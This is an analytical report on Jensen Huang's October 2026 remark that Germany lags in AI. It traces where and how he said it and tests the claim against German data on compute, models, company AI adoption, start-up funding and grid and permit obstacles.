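# Jensen Huang's October 2026 warning that Germany is falling behind in AI

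## What Huang said about Germany, and where he said it

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips and software AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use to build their systems. In mid-October 2026, during a tour of Europe, he told journalists that it pained him to see Germany so far behind in technology. He suspected that Europeans think too much, and he advised Germans to get going. A few days later he spoke much more warmly on stage in Berlin with Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. News coverage has often treated the two occasions as one, although they differed in place, audience and tone.

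In Berlin, Huang spoke at the Invest in Germany Summit, the German government's investor conference on 19 and 20 October. It was the first such summit, and Huang was the guest of honour, according to The Irish Times' *Merz hopes to cash in chips with Nvidia investments* (2026). Merz had reasons to court him. ABC News' *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (2026), an Associated Press report on the talk, describes Merz as struggling to revive growth after years of near-stagnation. Energy is expensive since Germany lost cheap Russian gas, Chinese carmakers compete in markets that German carmakers once dominated, and permits delay projects for years. Leaders like Merz hope that AI will bring growth, but they worry about how much Europe depends on American technology companies.

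Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, mostly specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. American and Chinese companies lead in building them. The Mittelstand is Germany's large class of small and medium-sized companies, many of them specialised manufacturers little known outside their industries.

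### The tour

Huang came to Berlin at the end of a week of announcements. Basu (2026), in *I am giving you money!*, reported on the stops for the American news site Axios. In France Huang announced investments in four start-ups, joked that he was "the biggest VC in Europe" (venture capitalist) and met President Emmanuel Macron. In Britain he announced stakes in five more from the stage of a converted London church, shouting that he was giving them money. In Sweden he unveiled a supercomputer backed by the country's leading industrialists. He then went to Germany, where he gave the stage talk on Monday 19 October and a keynote at GTC Berlin on Wednesday 21 October. GTC Berlin, Nvidia's developer conference, ran from 20 to 22 October, according to ComputerBase's *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026* (2026).

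According to Basu, Huang was trying to create customers. He promotes sovereign AI, which a country runs on infrastructure and data under its own control, and a country that takes his advice needs data centres full of chips. Wall Street, meanwhile, was asking how long demand for those chips would last, because some of the companies that had borrowed heavily to buy them looked financially shaky. Basu adds that countries seeking independence may end up relying more than ever on one American company. Huang's remark about Germany may still be true, but he stands to gain if Germans act on it.

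### The wording

The American business channel CNBC reported the London remark, which then spread through Germany and China in translation. 观察者网's *黄仁勋惋惜* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, has one of the fuller versions. In paraphrase, Huang said that nothing pained him more than to see a technologically first-rate country so far behind in technology. He thought the reason was perhaps that Europeans overthink things. He said Germany had a great deal of talent and should just get on with it. The headline of Rundschau Online's *„Nichts schmerzt mich mehr“* (2026), from a Cologne newspaper, gives the opening words in German with the same meaning.

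Huang attached no figure to his regret and named neither a field nor a rival. The translations also differ on what he was comparing. In Guancha's version, Germany *is* a first-rank country. In *黄仁勋直接对德国总理说* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报), it *once* led. In *黄仁勋在伦敦说了一句话，英国的创业者们该睡不着了* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技), it *ought* to be at the front. The Global Times wording implies that Germany has declined. Guancha's implies that a country still in the first rank has failed to carry its strength into a new field, which is a milder complaint and closer to what Huang went on to say in Berlin.

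He also spoke of technology in general. The press narrowed this to AI, as in the Euronews headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026). This is an interpretation, though a fair one given who was speaking and what he had come to Europe to sell.

Huang hedged about the cause. Guancha and the Global Times both report him as saying that Europeans "perhaps" overthink, which includes Germans only by implication. *老黄吐槽德国* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), omits the hedge and has him flatly blame Europeans for worrying too much and delaying too long. It also has him credit Germany with a strong industrial base. None of the versions mentions energy prices or slow permits, which the Associated Press put near the top of its list of obstacles and which can hold back a company that isn't overthinking.

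Huang's praise for German talent supports his call to act. If Germany has the people, a shortage of skill cannot be what holds it back, and hesitation is the more likely cause. In London, though, Huang did not specify what Germans should do. He saved that for the summit, where manufacturers were in the audience.

### Where and when he said it

The evidence favours London as the place where Huang made the remark, though several outlets place it in Berlin. *黄仁勋感慨德国科技发展落后* (2026), on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), reports that he made it in Berlin on 19 October while attending an event and the investment summit. Wallstreetcn also gives a Berlin event on that day.

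The Global Times treats the stage talk and the remark about Germany as separate occasions. It cites the American news site Business Insider for the talk and CNBC for the remark, which it says Huang made in London. Guancha also reports that Huang gave an interview in London, and notes that he had since gone on to Germany. Phoenix reports the remark alongside a rebuke to British entrepreneurs that Huang delivered to journalists in London. The Associated Press account of the stage talk contains no similar remark about Germany.

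The publication times also fit London. Euronews' *NVIDIA-Chef in Berlin* (2026), a German article whose headline already described Germany as left behind in AI, went online at 11:48 on the morning of 19 October. Huang and Merz spoke that evening, according to IT之家's *英伟达黄仁勋劝诫欧洲各国* (2026), the Chinese site IT Home's summary of Business Insider's reporting. Rundschau Online also published the remark while Huang was still expected at the summit as its star guest. These times alone don't rule out another Berlin event on Monday morning, but the attribution to CNBC and the pairing with the British remarks make London much more likely.

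The mistake probably arose because Euronews published its English article at 23:12 that night, after the talk. Readers who saw the quotation then, next to photographs of Huang and Merz on stage, would naturally assume that Huang had said it to the chancellor in person.

The day Huang spoke is much less certain than the location, London. The Global Times, citing CNBC, gives Friday 16 October, while the German technology site WinFuture gives Wednesday 14 October. Fortune's article on the London church event, which Basu links to, is dated 15 October, so Huang had reached London by Thursday at the latest. *黄仁勋“教育”英德* (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), places his criticism of Britain and Germany between 14 and 19 October. Wednesday fits these dates slightly better, and Friday may be the day CNBC ran the story, but Huang could have spoken to reporters more than once that week.

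### The same complaint about Britain

Huang also criticised Britain. According to Phoenix, he told the journalists in London that the country had clever people, a fine culture and plenty of energetic young people, but that the British, offered a million ways to succeed, would find the one reason not to try. He said they thought too much, and mentioned a saying at Nvidia about not overthinking things. IT Home adds that he called the British preoccupied with failure. According to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋骂醒英国* (2026), a column on the Phoenix site, he also blamed British finance and regulation for founders who cannot think big enough.

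Within a few days, possibly within one conversation, Huang gave Germany and Britain the same diagnosis. He praised their talent, blamed their hesitation and urged them to act. Britain's economy relies largely on services and Germany's relies heavily on building machines for export, so an explanation that fits both equally well is little help in understanding what is particular to Germany. His message is also a company motto, which he would presumably recommend to anyone. He may be right that both countries hesitate, but his words in London are better evidence of how he sees Europe than of a specifically German failing.

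Huang had been far kinder to Britain sixteen months earlier, at London Tech Week in June 2025. The government of the day had recently promised £1bn to increase the country's compute twentyfold, and Huang called British AI "perfect for take off". He told his hosts that their AI researchers made them "the envy of the world", as Sifted, a news site on European start-ups, reported. Britain still had those researchers in October 2026, but Huang was now talking about what the country did with them.

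His other message to Britain that week had a more obvious commercial side. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models*, reports that Huang advised the country not to depend on proprietary systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for critical work, and to adopt open models, which users can run on their own machines. Days later in Berlin, Nvidia presented a package for sovereign AI that combined its chips with a new family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

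### On stage with Merz

The fullest record of the talk at the summit is a Chinese translation on Guancha, 观察者网's *“世界科先声”编译* (2026). The talk opened with the moderator asking Merz what he would do first if he could swap jobs with Huang for a day. Merz joked that he would put on a leather jacket, Huang's trademark, fly to Berlin and tell the German chancellor that he was ready to invest. Huang replied that he was doing exactly that, and said that nobody was investing more in Germany than Nvidia, but gave no figure.

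He then told Nvidia's history through its work with German companies. In 2000, when Nvidia still made products only for computer games, the German firm ELSA brought it into the market for workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers and designers use. That business led Nvidia to the car industry. Audi put Nvidia's technology in its cars from 2005, and in 2020 Huang agreed with Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, to develop self-driving vehicles together. This account flattered Germany, which was useful to Huang because he was about to ask German manufacturers for more business.

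The English quotations in the Associated Press report have the same tone. Huang said that digital technology would not displace engineering, because "electrons will never replace atoms", and that AI would add to what German companies could already do. When Merz raised regulation, Huang asked him to "give Germany a chance", which was about the sharpest remark in the exchange. EconoTimes' *Merz Seeks Annual AI Talks With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), drawing on Nvidia's account, reports that Merz proposed meeting at least once a year to review Germany's progress. The government also concluded an AI agreement with Nvidia during the visit.

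Huang's message was still urgent. "This industrial revolution is so mighty, so powerful. You don't have another chance," he told the audience. The German hardware journalist Andreas Schilling headlined his article *Versöhnliche Worte und eine Warnung* ("Conciliatory words and a warning"). The main difference from London was the blame. Huang had described Germany to reporters there as a place that had let itself fall behind, but beside its chancellor he described a place with one great opportunity in front of it. The two views are compatible, and the second is the obvious one for a guest at an investment summit to voice.

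Huang had also praised Germany before the summit. In November 2025, at the Berlin launch of a data centre project with Germany's largest telecoms company, he called the country's engineering and industrial strengths "legendary" and said that AI was now supercharging them, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The London remark differs from both that speech and his summit remarks, at least in tone.

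### The keynote

By Wednesday Huang was cheerful. Nvidia had scheduled a two-hour keynote for 11 a.m. at the Tempodrom, a Berlin concert hall. About 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists attended, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026). "Europe's AI economy is starting, and it's accelerating, and it's great to see," he told them. He repeatedly named Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Audi.

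This is compatible with what he had said in London, since a region can be far behind and still speed up, and saying in late 2026 that it is "starting" is not much praise. But he now emphasised what Europe could buy rather than what it had missed. Huang presented a ready-made computing centre in a box like a shipping container, which by his account cuts the time needed to set up a data centre from months to days. Europe is short of compute, so the product is relevant there, and his company makes it. KSL's *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (2026) reports that he also argued that Europe's engineering expertise gives it an edge in robotics and physical AI, Nvidia's term for AI that controls robots, machines and vehicles.

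Greenpeace protesters briefly interrupted the speech with a banner urging Huang to clean up his business. He promised to talk to them later and asked the guards not to handle them roughly. A robot demonstration then showed that physical AI still needs much improvement. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*, noted weaknesses in how the robot moved, understood instructions and carried them out.

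Huang's underlying demand on Germany did not change. On the day of the keynote, he called on German business to concentrate fully on using AI, according to ntv's *Nvidia-Chef fordert von deutscher Wirtschaft Fokus auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The message from the rest of the conference was similar. Rißka (2026), in *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026*, summed up the mood of more than 150 sessions: Europe was in very good shape and only needed to become a little more "crazy and open".

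## What Germany lacks, checked against the figures

Huang argues that Germany has what AI requires but fails to act on it. On stage in Berlin, he called German science and technology world class and praised the country's grounding in mathematics, according to Guancha's translation. He said that some of Nvidia's basic inventions had come from its offices in Germany, where it has 1,000 employees.

He also gave a short history that identifies the weakness more precisely than his London remark did. He said electrification turned Germany, the United States and Japan into great industrial centres. In the computing age, the US moved much of its heavy manufacturing to China, and Chinese industry developed alongside the computer industry. He thinks China may now be the only country equally strong in manufacturing and computer science. His account implies that Germany kept its factories but never became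 as strong in software.

Calling a country behind in AI can mean that it has too few computers, no leading models, companies that don't use the technology, or start-ups that can't raise money. Germany is very far behind in some of these ways, but its companies use AI more than the European average.

### Compute

The gap is easiest to see in compute. The Associated Press report on Huang's keynote, carried by ABC News, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5% and the US share at 75%, so the US has about 15 times as much. If "Europe" means the EU, the US has about 20 times as much per person, based on populations of roughly 340 million in the US and 450 million in the EU. The report does not explain how these shares were calculated or break Europe down by country.

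For *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), published by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, the Borderstep Institute measured data centres by the electrical power available to them. German data centres had 2,980 megawatts in 2025, of which 530 served AI. The US already had 48,000 megawatts in 2024, 16 times the German total, and China had 38,000. The ten largest American data centres together had as much capacity as all 2,000 in Germany. American operators add more than four times Germany's total capacity every year.

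Population explains part of this. Germany has about 36 watts of data-centre capacity per person, roughly a quarter of the US figure of about 140 but slightly more than China's, which is about 27. For training a large model, though, total capacity matters more than capacity per person, because training requires a great many chips working together.

These ratios are rough. Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* puts world data-centre capacity at about 90 gigawatts in 2025. Bitkom's figures for the US and China in 2024 add up to 86, which would leave almost nothing for everyone else, so the consultancy and the association must be counting differently. Counting is also hard because large international companies treat the figures for their German sites as trade secrets, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch notes in *Germany's Data Center Boom is Pushing the Power Grid to its Limits*. Even if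 the true American figure were only half of Bitkom's, though, the US would still have eight times Germany's capacity with four times its population.

Germany's share of the world's servers has also fallen, from 3.5% in 2015 to 2.5%, according to an earlier Bitkom study reproduced in Euro Security's *BITKOM: Data centres: Germany loses ground*. The study put the country's total at 2.4 million servers. German operators' capacity grew by 9% in 2025, but operators elsewhere are building faster.

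The gap between individual sites is even wider than the gap between national totals. In late 2025, Bitkom found no very large data centre in Germany that ran only AI. Deutsche Telekom now runs the country's best-known AI site, the Industrial AI Cloud, a data centre with roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips. According to Bitkom, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI are planning systems with hundreds of thousands of such chips, and up to a million, about 100 times as many as Telekom's site has.

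A German company can use AI without a German data centre by renting computing power abroad or buying a finished service over the internet. The shortage is worse for developers who train their own models. "The big bottleneck is compute," said Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, president of the investment firm General Catalyst, before Huang's keynote. Her firm invests in AI companies and would gain from cheaper capacity, but the figures support her claim. They also support Huang's, since compute is the measure on which Germany is most clearly "so far behind". Nvidia would also earn more if Germany caught up on compute than on any other measure.

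### Plans for more capacity

German operators intend to build more AI capacity. Bitkom expects it to almost quadruple by 2030, to 2,020 megawatts, which would be 40% of all German data-centre capacity. Developers had announced projects of more than 1,800 megawatts in Frankfurt and 888 megawatts in the state of Brandenburg. In Dummerstorf, a municipality near the Baltic coast, local people were discussing a single site of about 1,000 megawatts, nearly twice Germany's total AI capacity at the time.

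Nearly quadrupling Germany's AI capacity would barely raise its share of the world total, because other countries are building too. Roland Berger expects data-centre capacity worldwide to reach nearly 350 gigawatts by 2035, and AI's share of the load to rise from 20% to nearly 60%. That would take AI from about 18 gigawatts in 2025 to about 210 in 2035. At a steady growth rate, the world's AI capacity would multiply by about 3.4 in the first five years, compared with 3.8 for Germany's.

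The EU's ambitions go further. On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, its special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) reports that the blueprint's main target is 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the economist and Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the German economist Monika Schnitzer and others had proposed the same target in September.

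To raise its share from 5% to 15% while the total grows by a factor of 3.4, Europe would need about ten times as much AI capacity in five years. Nobody has committed to this. Cuomo's headline presents the target as the Commission's, but The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026) describes the blueprint as a non-binding agenda.

The EU also wants companies to build AI gigafactories, very large versions of the data centres that it and Nvidia call AI factories. When the Commission announced the programme in February 2025, it described sites with about 100,000 advanced chips. Each would be ten times the size of the Industrial AI Cloud but smaller than the systems OpenAI and xAI were planning that year.

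Snabe's tone resembles Huang's. He gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). He also shares Huang's optimism about industry. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that his blueprint calls on Europe to lead in the industries where AI has the most potential. Snabe is an EU official who does not sell chips, and he set an even shorter deadline six weeks after Huang's warning, so Huang's alarm reflects more than a commercial interest.

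### Models

No German company makes a frontier model. *Der Deutschland Case* (2026), by eco, Germany's association of internet businesses, acknowledges that American and Chinese companies dominate the development of the general models that others build on.

The German developers with an international reputation specialise. Black Forest Labs, a Freiburg company in which Nvidia invested in 2025, makes models that generate and edit images. DeepL, in Cologne, became known for translation. Germans once hoped that Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, would build a large language model that could compete with OpenAI's, but in 2024 it turned to helping companies and public authorities use AI. A company can do very well with a specialised model, but it is not competing with the American and Chinese developers whose models write software, analyse documents and do research.

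For general models, "far behind" if anything understates Germany's position, because the country is not competing. Many Germans reply that it does not need to. According to eco, the public pays too much attention to the contest over the largest models, and Germany's opportunity lies in renewing its existing industrial strengths. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, makes the same case in its *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026), naming manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and medical technology as the places to apply AI. Merz told the summit that he wants Germany to be among the most advanced countries at using AI in industry.

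All of them have an obvious reason to prefer a contest that Germany could still win. Their argument is sound but incomplete. A machine builder can profit from a model someone else trained, much as German carmakers profit from Nvidia's chips, but the model's owner sets the price and terms and can withdraw it. Open models, which Huang had recommended to Britain a few days earlier, would reduce this dependence, though a company that runs them still needs chips.

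If Germany chooses to compete in using AI, the number of companies that use it becomes the most important figure.

### Use in companies

Huang's warning fits poorly with the share of German companies that use AI. In 2026, 37% of companies with at least ten employees used it, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* explains that statistical offices across the EU run the same survey every year, so the results are comparable between member states. In 2025 the EU average was 20%, according to Statistik Austria (2026), compared with 26% in Germany and 30% in Austria, one of the leading countries.

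Comparing Germany with the US or China is much harder because neither country takes part in the EU survey. The US Census Bureau asks employers of every size about their AI use in the previous two weeks, while Destatis leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees. Small companies use AI less, so the American method produces lower percentages, and a lower American figure would not prove that Germany is ahead. Official statistics support the claim that German companies are ahead of most of Europe, but they do not show how German companies compare with American or Chinese ones.

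Other German surveys give very different numbers, mainly because they count different businesses. Bitkom interviews companies with at least 20 employees and reports its newest result in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). The IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, counts establishments in *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026), so a company with several sites can appear more than once. KfW Research, part of the state development bank KfW, covers the Mittelstand, including businesses with fewer than five employees, in *Small and medium-sized enterprises are increasingly using artificial intelligence* (2026).

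| Who counted | When | Which businesses | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | September 2026 | Companies with 20 or more employees | 57% |
| Bitkom | January and February 2026 | Companies with 20 or more employees | 41% |
| Destatis | 2026 | Companies with 10 or more employees | 37% |
| Destatis | 2025 | Companies with 10 or more employees | 26% |
| IAB | Second half of 2025 | Establishments | About 33% |
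| KfW Research | 2022 to 2024 | Small and medium-sized companies, including the smallest | 20% |

All the surveys with earlier rounds show rapid growth. KfW's figure for 2016 to 2018 was 4%, and Bitkom's latest share is almost triple that of its survey two years earlier. Growth this fast means that German companies are doing more than thinking about AI.

Most establishments that use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rely on common, freely accessible tools, and only a small share train models on their own data (IAB, 2026). *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026) found the same preference for simple, general tools among small and medium-sized companies. Of these companies, 14% use AI to generate language and 10% to recognise text, while demanding and specialised techniques are rarer.

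German companies also seldom use AI where Huang thinks they have the most to gain. In the Destatis survey, 35% of the companies with AI used it for marketing and sales, the most common use, followed by administration at 31% (Knauth 2026, *Befragung zu IT-Technologien*). In Bitkom's September survey, 72% used it to handle customer enquiries, but only 22% used it in production and 16% in research and development (Schäfer 2026, *Bitkom-Umfrage*). Only 11% of the companies with AI used agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

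Merz told the summit that the data inside German companies is the country's secret weapon. In Bitkom's survey from early 2026, however, 61% of companies said they made little or no use of their data, and only 5% said they used it fully.

A critic could fairly say that AI use in Germany is widespread but shallow. That would support part of Huang's complaint only if companies elsewhere use AI more deeply, which the German surveys cannot show. German managers tend to be less critical than Huang. When Bitkom asked them where the German economy stands worldwide in digitalisation, 10% placed it in the leading group, 63% in the middle of the field and 16% among the stragglers, while 7% considered it hopelessly behind.

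### Money for start-ups

Nvidia's investments are evidence about capital in Germany. According to Guancha's translation, Huang told the summit that Nvidia had invested nearly $1 billion in the country in the past year and would invest in four more companies that week. He said this had made Nvidia one of Germany's largest venture capital investors, and he advised other investors to hurry before he took all the good deals.

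He meant it as praise, but it also suggests how little venture capital Germany has. Merz reminded the audience that Germany is the world's third-largest economy. If an American chip designer can become one of its largest venture investors with $1 billion a year, German investors are putting in little for an economy of that size. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, described the same weakness across Europe in his 2024 competitiveness report for the European Commission. By his figures, the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the US and 40% for China.

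Germany also does not get an especially large share of Nvidia's money. Huang said in his keynote that the company had put $10 billion into European start-ups and partners in the past year, which puts Germany's share at about a tenth. That is less than the size of its economy would suggest, though a few very large stakes elsewhere could explain the difference.

Capital matters most once a start-up has a working product. Local investors can fund the small early rounds, but an AI company that then wants to train bigger models or sell abroad may need hundreds of millions. If nobody at home can supply that much, it turns to American investors, stays small or moves. Urging its founders to act would not help much with this lack of funding.

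Established companies could fill some of the gap by buying from start-ups or investing in them, and Huang has a better case here. In Bitkom's survey from early 2026, two-thirds of companies did not work with start-ups. Only 14% developed products with them and 9% held stakes in them. Trying a start-up's product costs far less than building a data centre, so scarce capital is a weaker excuse for not doing it.

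For data centres, money seems to be less of a problem. German operators invested €12 billion in hardware and €3.5 billion in buildings in 2025, a record according to Bitkom. That is small beside the roughly $750 billion that Roland Berger expects the largest cloud companies to spend worldwide in 2026. But KPMG finds in *Data centres between billion euro investments and capital outflow* that German projects fail more for lack of grid capacity than for lack of investors.

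### Why Germany builds so few data centres

This finding fits poorly with Huang's explanation, because a company that has the money and the will to build but is waiting for a grid connection is not overthinking. In Frankfurt, which has more than a third of German data-centre capacity, no connections are free for the next few years, according to AlgorithmWatch. Its agreement with KPMG about the grid carries some weight, because AlgorithmWatch is critical of the boom and KPMG wants more of it.

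Electricity is also expensive. Bitkom describes German prices as very high even by European standards, and Draghi found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for power as American companies. German data centres were on course to use 21.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. At that level of use, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs the industry €213 million a year.

Bitkom says planning and approval take considerably longer in Germany than the EU average and about six months longer than the law prescribes. That overrun would use up between a third and a half of the time that Snabe gives Europe to catch up. Germany also has its own rules on how efficiently data centres must use energy and how much of it they must reuse, and Bitkom wants the government to align these with European rules. The governing parties have declared digital infrastructure to be of overriding public interest.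 KPMG argues that this has yet to change how planning offices work, which could, for example, carry out environmental assessments and planning approvals at the same time instead of one after the other.

Bitkom represents companies that would profit from cheap power and quick permits, so it may overstate how much these would help. But Huang himself told Europeans at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that they had to get serious about increasing their energy supply if they wanted to invest in AI infrastructure. In London nine months later, he attributed Germany's lag to a mindset.

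One case looks more like what he described there. Christian Bruch, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, complained about a dispute that ended with a decision to halt a data-centre project. "Frankly, things like this leave me at a loss," he said, according to Newswav's *Siemens Energy chief warns Germany is lagging on data centres*. He thought Europe could still become a serious player in AI if it was willing to build. Siemens Energy sells equipment for power plants and grids, so Bruch too has something to gain. Still, people decided to halt the project, and they might have decided differently if the public mood had been different.

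### What holds companies back

Even if Europeans overthink, that hardly explains why most German companies don't use AI. Knauth reports that in a Destatis survey, only 18% of the companies without AI had ever considered using it. The companies that had considered it make up about 11% of all German companies with ten or more employees, while roughly 52% neither use AI nor have considered it.

Similarly, the IAB found that 88% of establishments without AI saw no suitable use for it. The researchers also compared establishments by how far AI could speed up the work done there. Even in the group with the greatest potential, 85% of non-users saw no use for it, only slightly fewer than the 91% in the group with the least. Christian Kagerl, one of the researchers, suspects that many have not translated the potential into concrete applications, and he advises them to try AI on specific tasks. Huang's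 advice is similar, but he was criticising people who know what AI could do for them and hesitate, while Kagerl is addressing people who don't yet know.

Larger companies come closer to Huang's picture. In Bitkom's early 2026 survey of companies with at least 20 employees, 48% were planning or discussing the use of AI, while 41% already used it. A visitor who mostly meets managers of such companies could easily conclude that Germans talk too much. By September, the share using AI had risen to 57%, so many of the companies that had been planning or discussing it had evidently begun to use it.

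Bitkom also asked companies what slows down their digitalisation in general. Slow decision-making (40%) and too little willingness to take risks (37%) come close to overthinking. Far more companies cited data protection (77%), a shortage of skilled staff (70%) and lack of time (66%), while 48% cited lack of money. Only 13% cited doubts about the economic benefit.

Companies that don't use AI mostly blame a lack of knowledge. In Bitkom's September survey, 85% of them cited a lack of technical know-how, 66% legal hurdles and uncertainty, and 63% costs that were hard to predict, according to Schäfer. Only 30% saw no suitable use for AI, compared with 88% in the IAB survey. The surveys were about a year apart and covered different businesses, and small establishments probably account for much of the difference.

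These surveys contradict Huang most directly on skills. He praised German talent, but German companies say they cannot find enough of it. Both can be true, because a country may train excellent mathematicians and engineers and still have too few people who can connect an AI system to a thirty-year-old production line. Manufacturers in the IAB study named technical and organisational hurdles, such as incompatible IT systems and inadequate data, much more often than service companies did.

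The 40% who admitted to slow decisions may understate the problem, because managers in such surveys are describing their own companies and find it easier to blame a law or the labour market than themselves. Moreover, 78% agreed that Germany's economic crisis is partly a crisis of hesitant digitalisation, which is close to what Huang said in London.

Comparisons between companies avoid some of this bias. In the Destatis survey, 73% of companies with more than 250 employees used AI, but only 33% of those with 10 to 49. Both groups operate under the same laws and in the same national culture. If deliberation were the main obstacle, large companies, with their committees and legal departments, should be slower to adopt AI. The difference is much easier to explain by large companies' greater resources, including specialists, time to experiment and money for projects that fail.

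Austrian companies work under the same European data protection law as German ones and, by Huang's account, should share the European habit of overthinking. Yet in 2025 they used AI slightly more than German companies did, and one and a half times as much as the EU average. Neither European law nor a European temperament can explain these differences within Europe.

Still, nobody can completely separate culture from cost. Cautious voters elect governments that write detailed planning laws, which slow permits and raise developers' costs. Investors who dislike risk leave start-ups short of capital. A manager who says that the costs of AI are hard to predict may be describing a real problem or looking for a reason to wait. Huang could reply that people who think too much created the obstacles in these surveys.

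His explanation would at least have to account for the large foreign companies that run data centres in Germany. They bring their own money and habits, and they face the same shortage of grid connections in Frankfurt as everyone else.

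## What Huang urged German industry to do

On stage in Berlin, Huang gave German manufacturers much more detailed advice than in London, where he told them to get going. He explained why he thinks Germany can make up ground now, after decades in which other countries gained more from computers, and what companies should do. Most of his advice concerns factories and engineering offices, where German companies still use AI much less than in marketing or customer service.

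### Why he thinks the contest is open again

Huang said in Berlin that Germany kept its factories through the computing age while the US moved much of its heavy industry to China. He therefore counts Germany, Japan and China as today's three industrial powers, according to Guancha's translation.

Huang flattered his hosts by leaving out the US. By World Bank figures, American manufacturers still add more than three times as much value as German ones, and only China's add more than America's. Huang has a better case if he means how much a country depends on manufacturing, which makes up nearly a fifth of the German economy and about a tenth of the American one.

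He then said that AI is resetting the competition. For half a century the decisive skill was programming, and Americans were the best at it. Now a user can describe what a program should do, and the computer writes it. AI systems contain the skill that the software industry built up over decades, so even a machine builder that never managed to hire good programmers can use it. Huang argued that AI cannot supply the experience of making physical things, which Germany has plenty of.

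The argument is sound but limited. AI now writes a lot of software, and when one part of a product becomes cheaper to make, the parts that stay scarce become more valuable. A company with excellent gearboxes and mediocre software therefore gains more from cheap programming than one whose software was already excellent.

But the American lead may pass from American programmers to the American companies that own the best models and the largest data centres. Germany is very weak in both. Cheap programming also helps factories in other countries. Huang described China as strong in manufacturing and in computer science, and if AI makes computer science skills common, China will still be strong in manufacturing. His reasoning implies that German machine builders should worry more about Chinese machine builders than about Californian software companies.

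Huang said that Germans don't have another chance, but in Guancha's translation he immediately added that people should always assume this, whether or not it is true. The remark was therefore advice about planning rather than a forecast.

But a company that believes it has only one chance may buy in a hurry, and early buyers of AI have paid heavily. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. A company that waited paid far less for the same ability but lost two years of learning how to use it, which is the better argument for Huang's urgency.

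### Refining data at home

Huang said Germany's industrial data and expertise are a natural resource that "belongs to the nation", according to ABC News. He said Germans should import AI technology, use it to refine their data and keep the result. "You should not export your culture, export your values, export your knowledge," he said. He saw no sense in sending all that abroad and buying it back as finished German intelligence, which is like exporting iron ore and importing steel.

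A German maker of packaging machines, for example, might have twenty years of records on vibration, temperature and breakdowns. If it gives these to a foreign software company, that company can train a model to predict breakdowns and sell it to every packaging machine maker worldwide. The German company could instead train the model itself and sell the predictions along with its machines. It can do this without a frontier model by training an open model further on its own records, which takes far less compute than starting from scratch.

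The comparison with a natural resource is weaker on ownership, because industrial data belong to companies more than to nations, and often to foreign companies. Germany exports most of the machines it builds, so many records of how those machines behave come from factories abroad. Within the EU, the Data Act has since September 2025 given users of connected machines a right to the data those machines generate, and a manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use the data.

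Many companies in the Mittelstand also have too little data to refine alone. A specialised manufacturer may see a particular fault only a few times a year, and a model cannot learn much from so few cases. Manufacturers could pool their records, but they would be sharing them with competitors. The car industry has partly solved this with Catena-X, a network through which carmakers and suppliers exchange data under common rules. A large company like Siemens can follow Huang's advice to hold on to its knowledge more easily than a company with 80 employees can.

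The Associated Press interpreted Huang's remarks as also addressing a legal worry. American authorities can use subpoenas and criminal warrants to demand data from servers that American companies own, even when the servers are in Europe. Keeping data in Germany therefore protects it from such demands only if the operator is also beyond the reach of American law. Huang's formula of imported technology and domestic data does not ensure this, because the imported technology may well be an American cloud service.

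Huang's advice serves Nvidia's interest in selling chips, as does his general case for sovereign AI, but it is still good for a company whose data are valuable and hard to find elsewhere. He broadened the advice in his keynote two days later, saying that Europe should produce AI and not only consume it, according to KSL.

### Teaching AI what older workers know

Huang said he wouldn't be surprised if most Mittelstand companies were struggling with a shrinking workforce. As skilled workers grow old, the craft they built up over their careers is lost. He wanted these workers to pass it on to AI: "Let them codify, let them program, let them teach this artificial intelligence."

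He is right about the demography. Destatis calculated in 2022 that 12.9 million people in the German labour force, almost 30% of the total, would reach retirement age by 2036. His warning about second chances is most literally true here, because a company can't interview a toolmaker who has died, whereas it can still buy chips next year.

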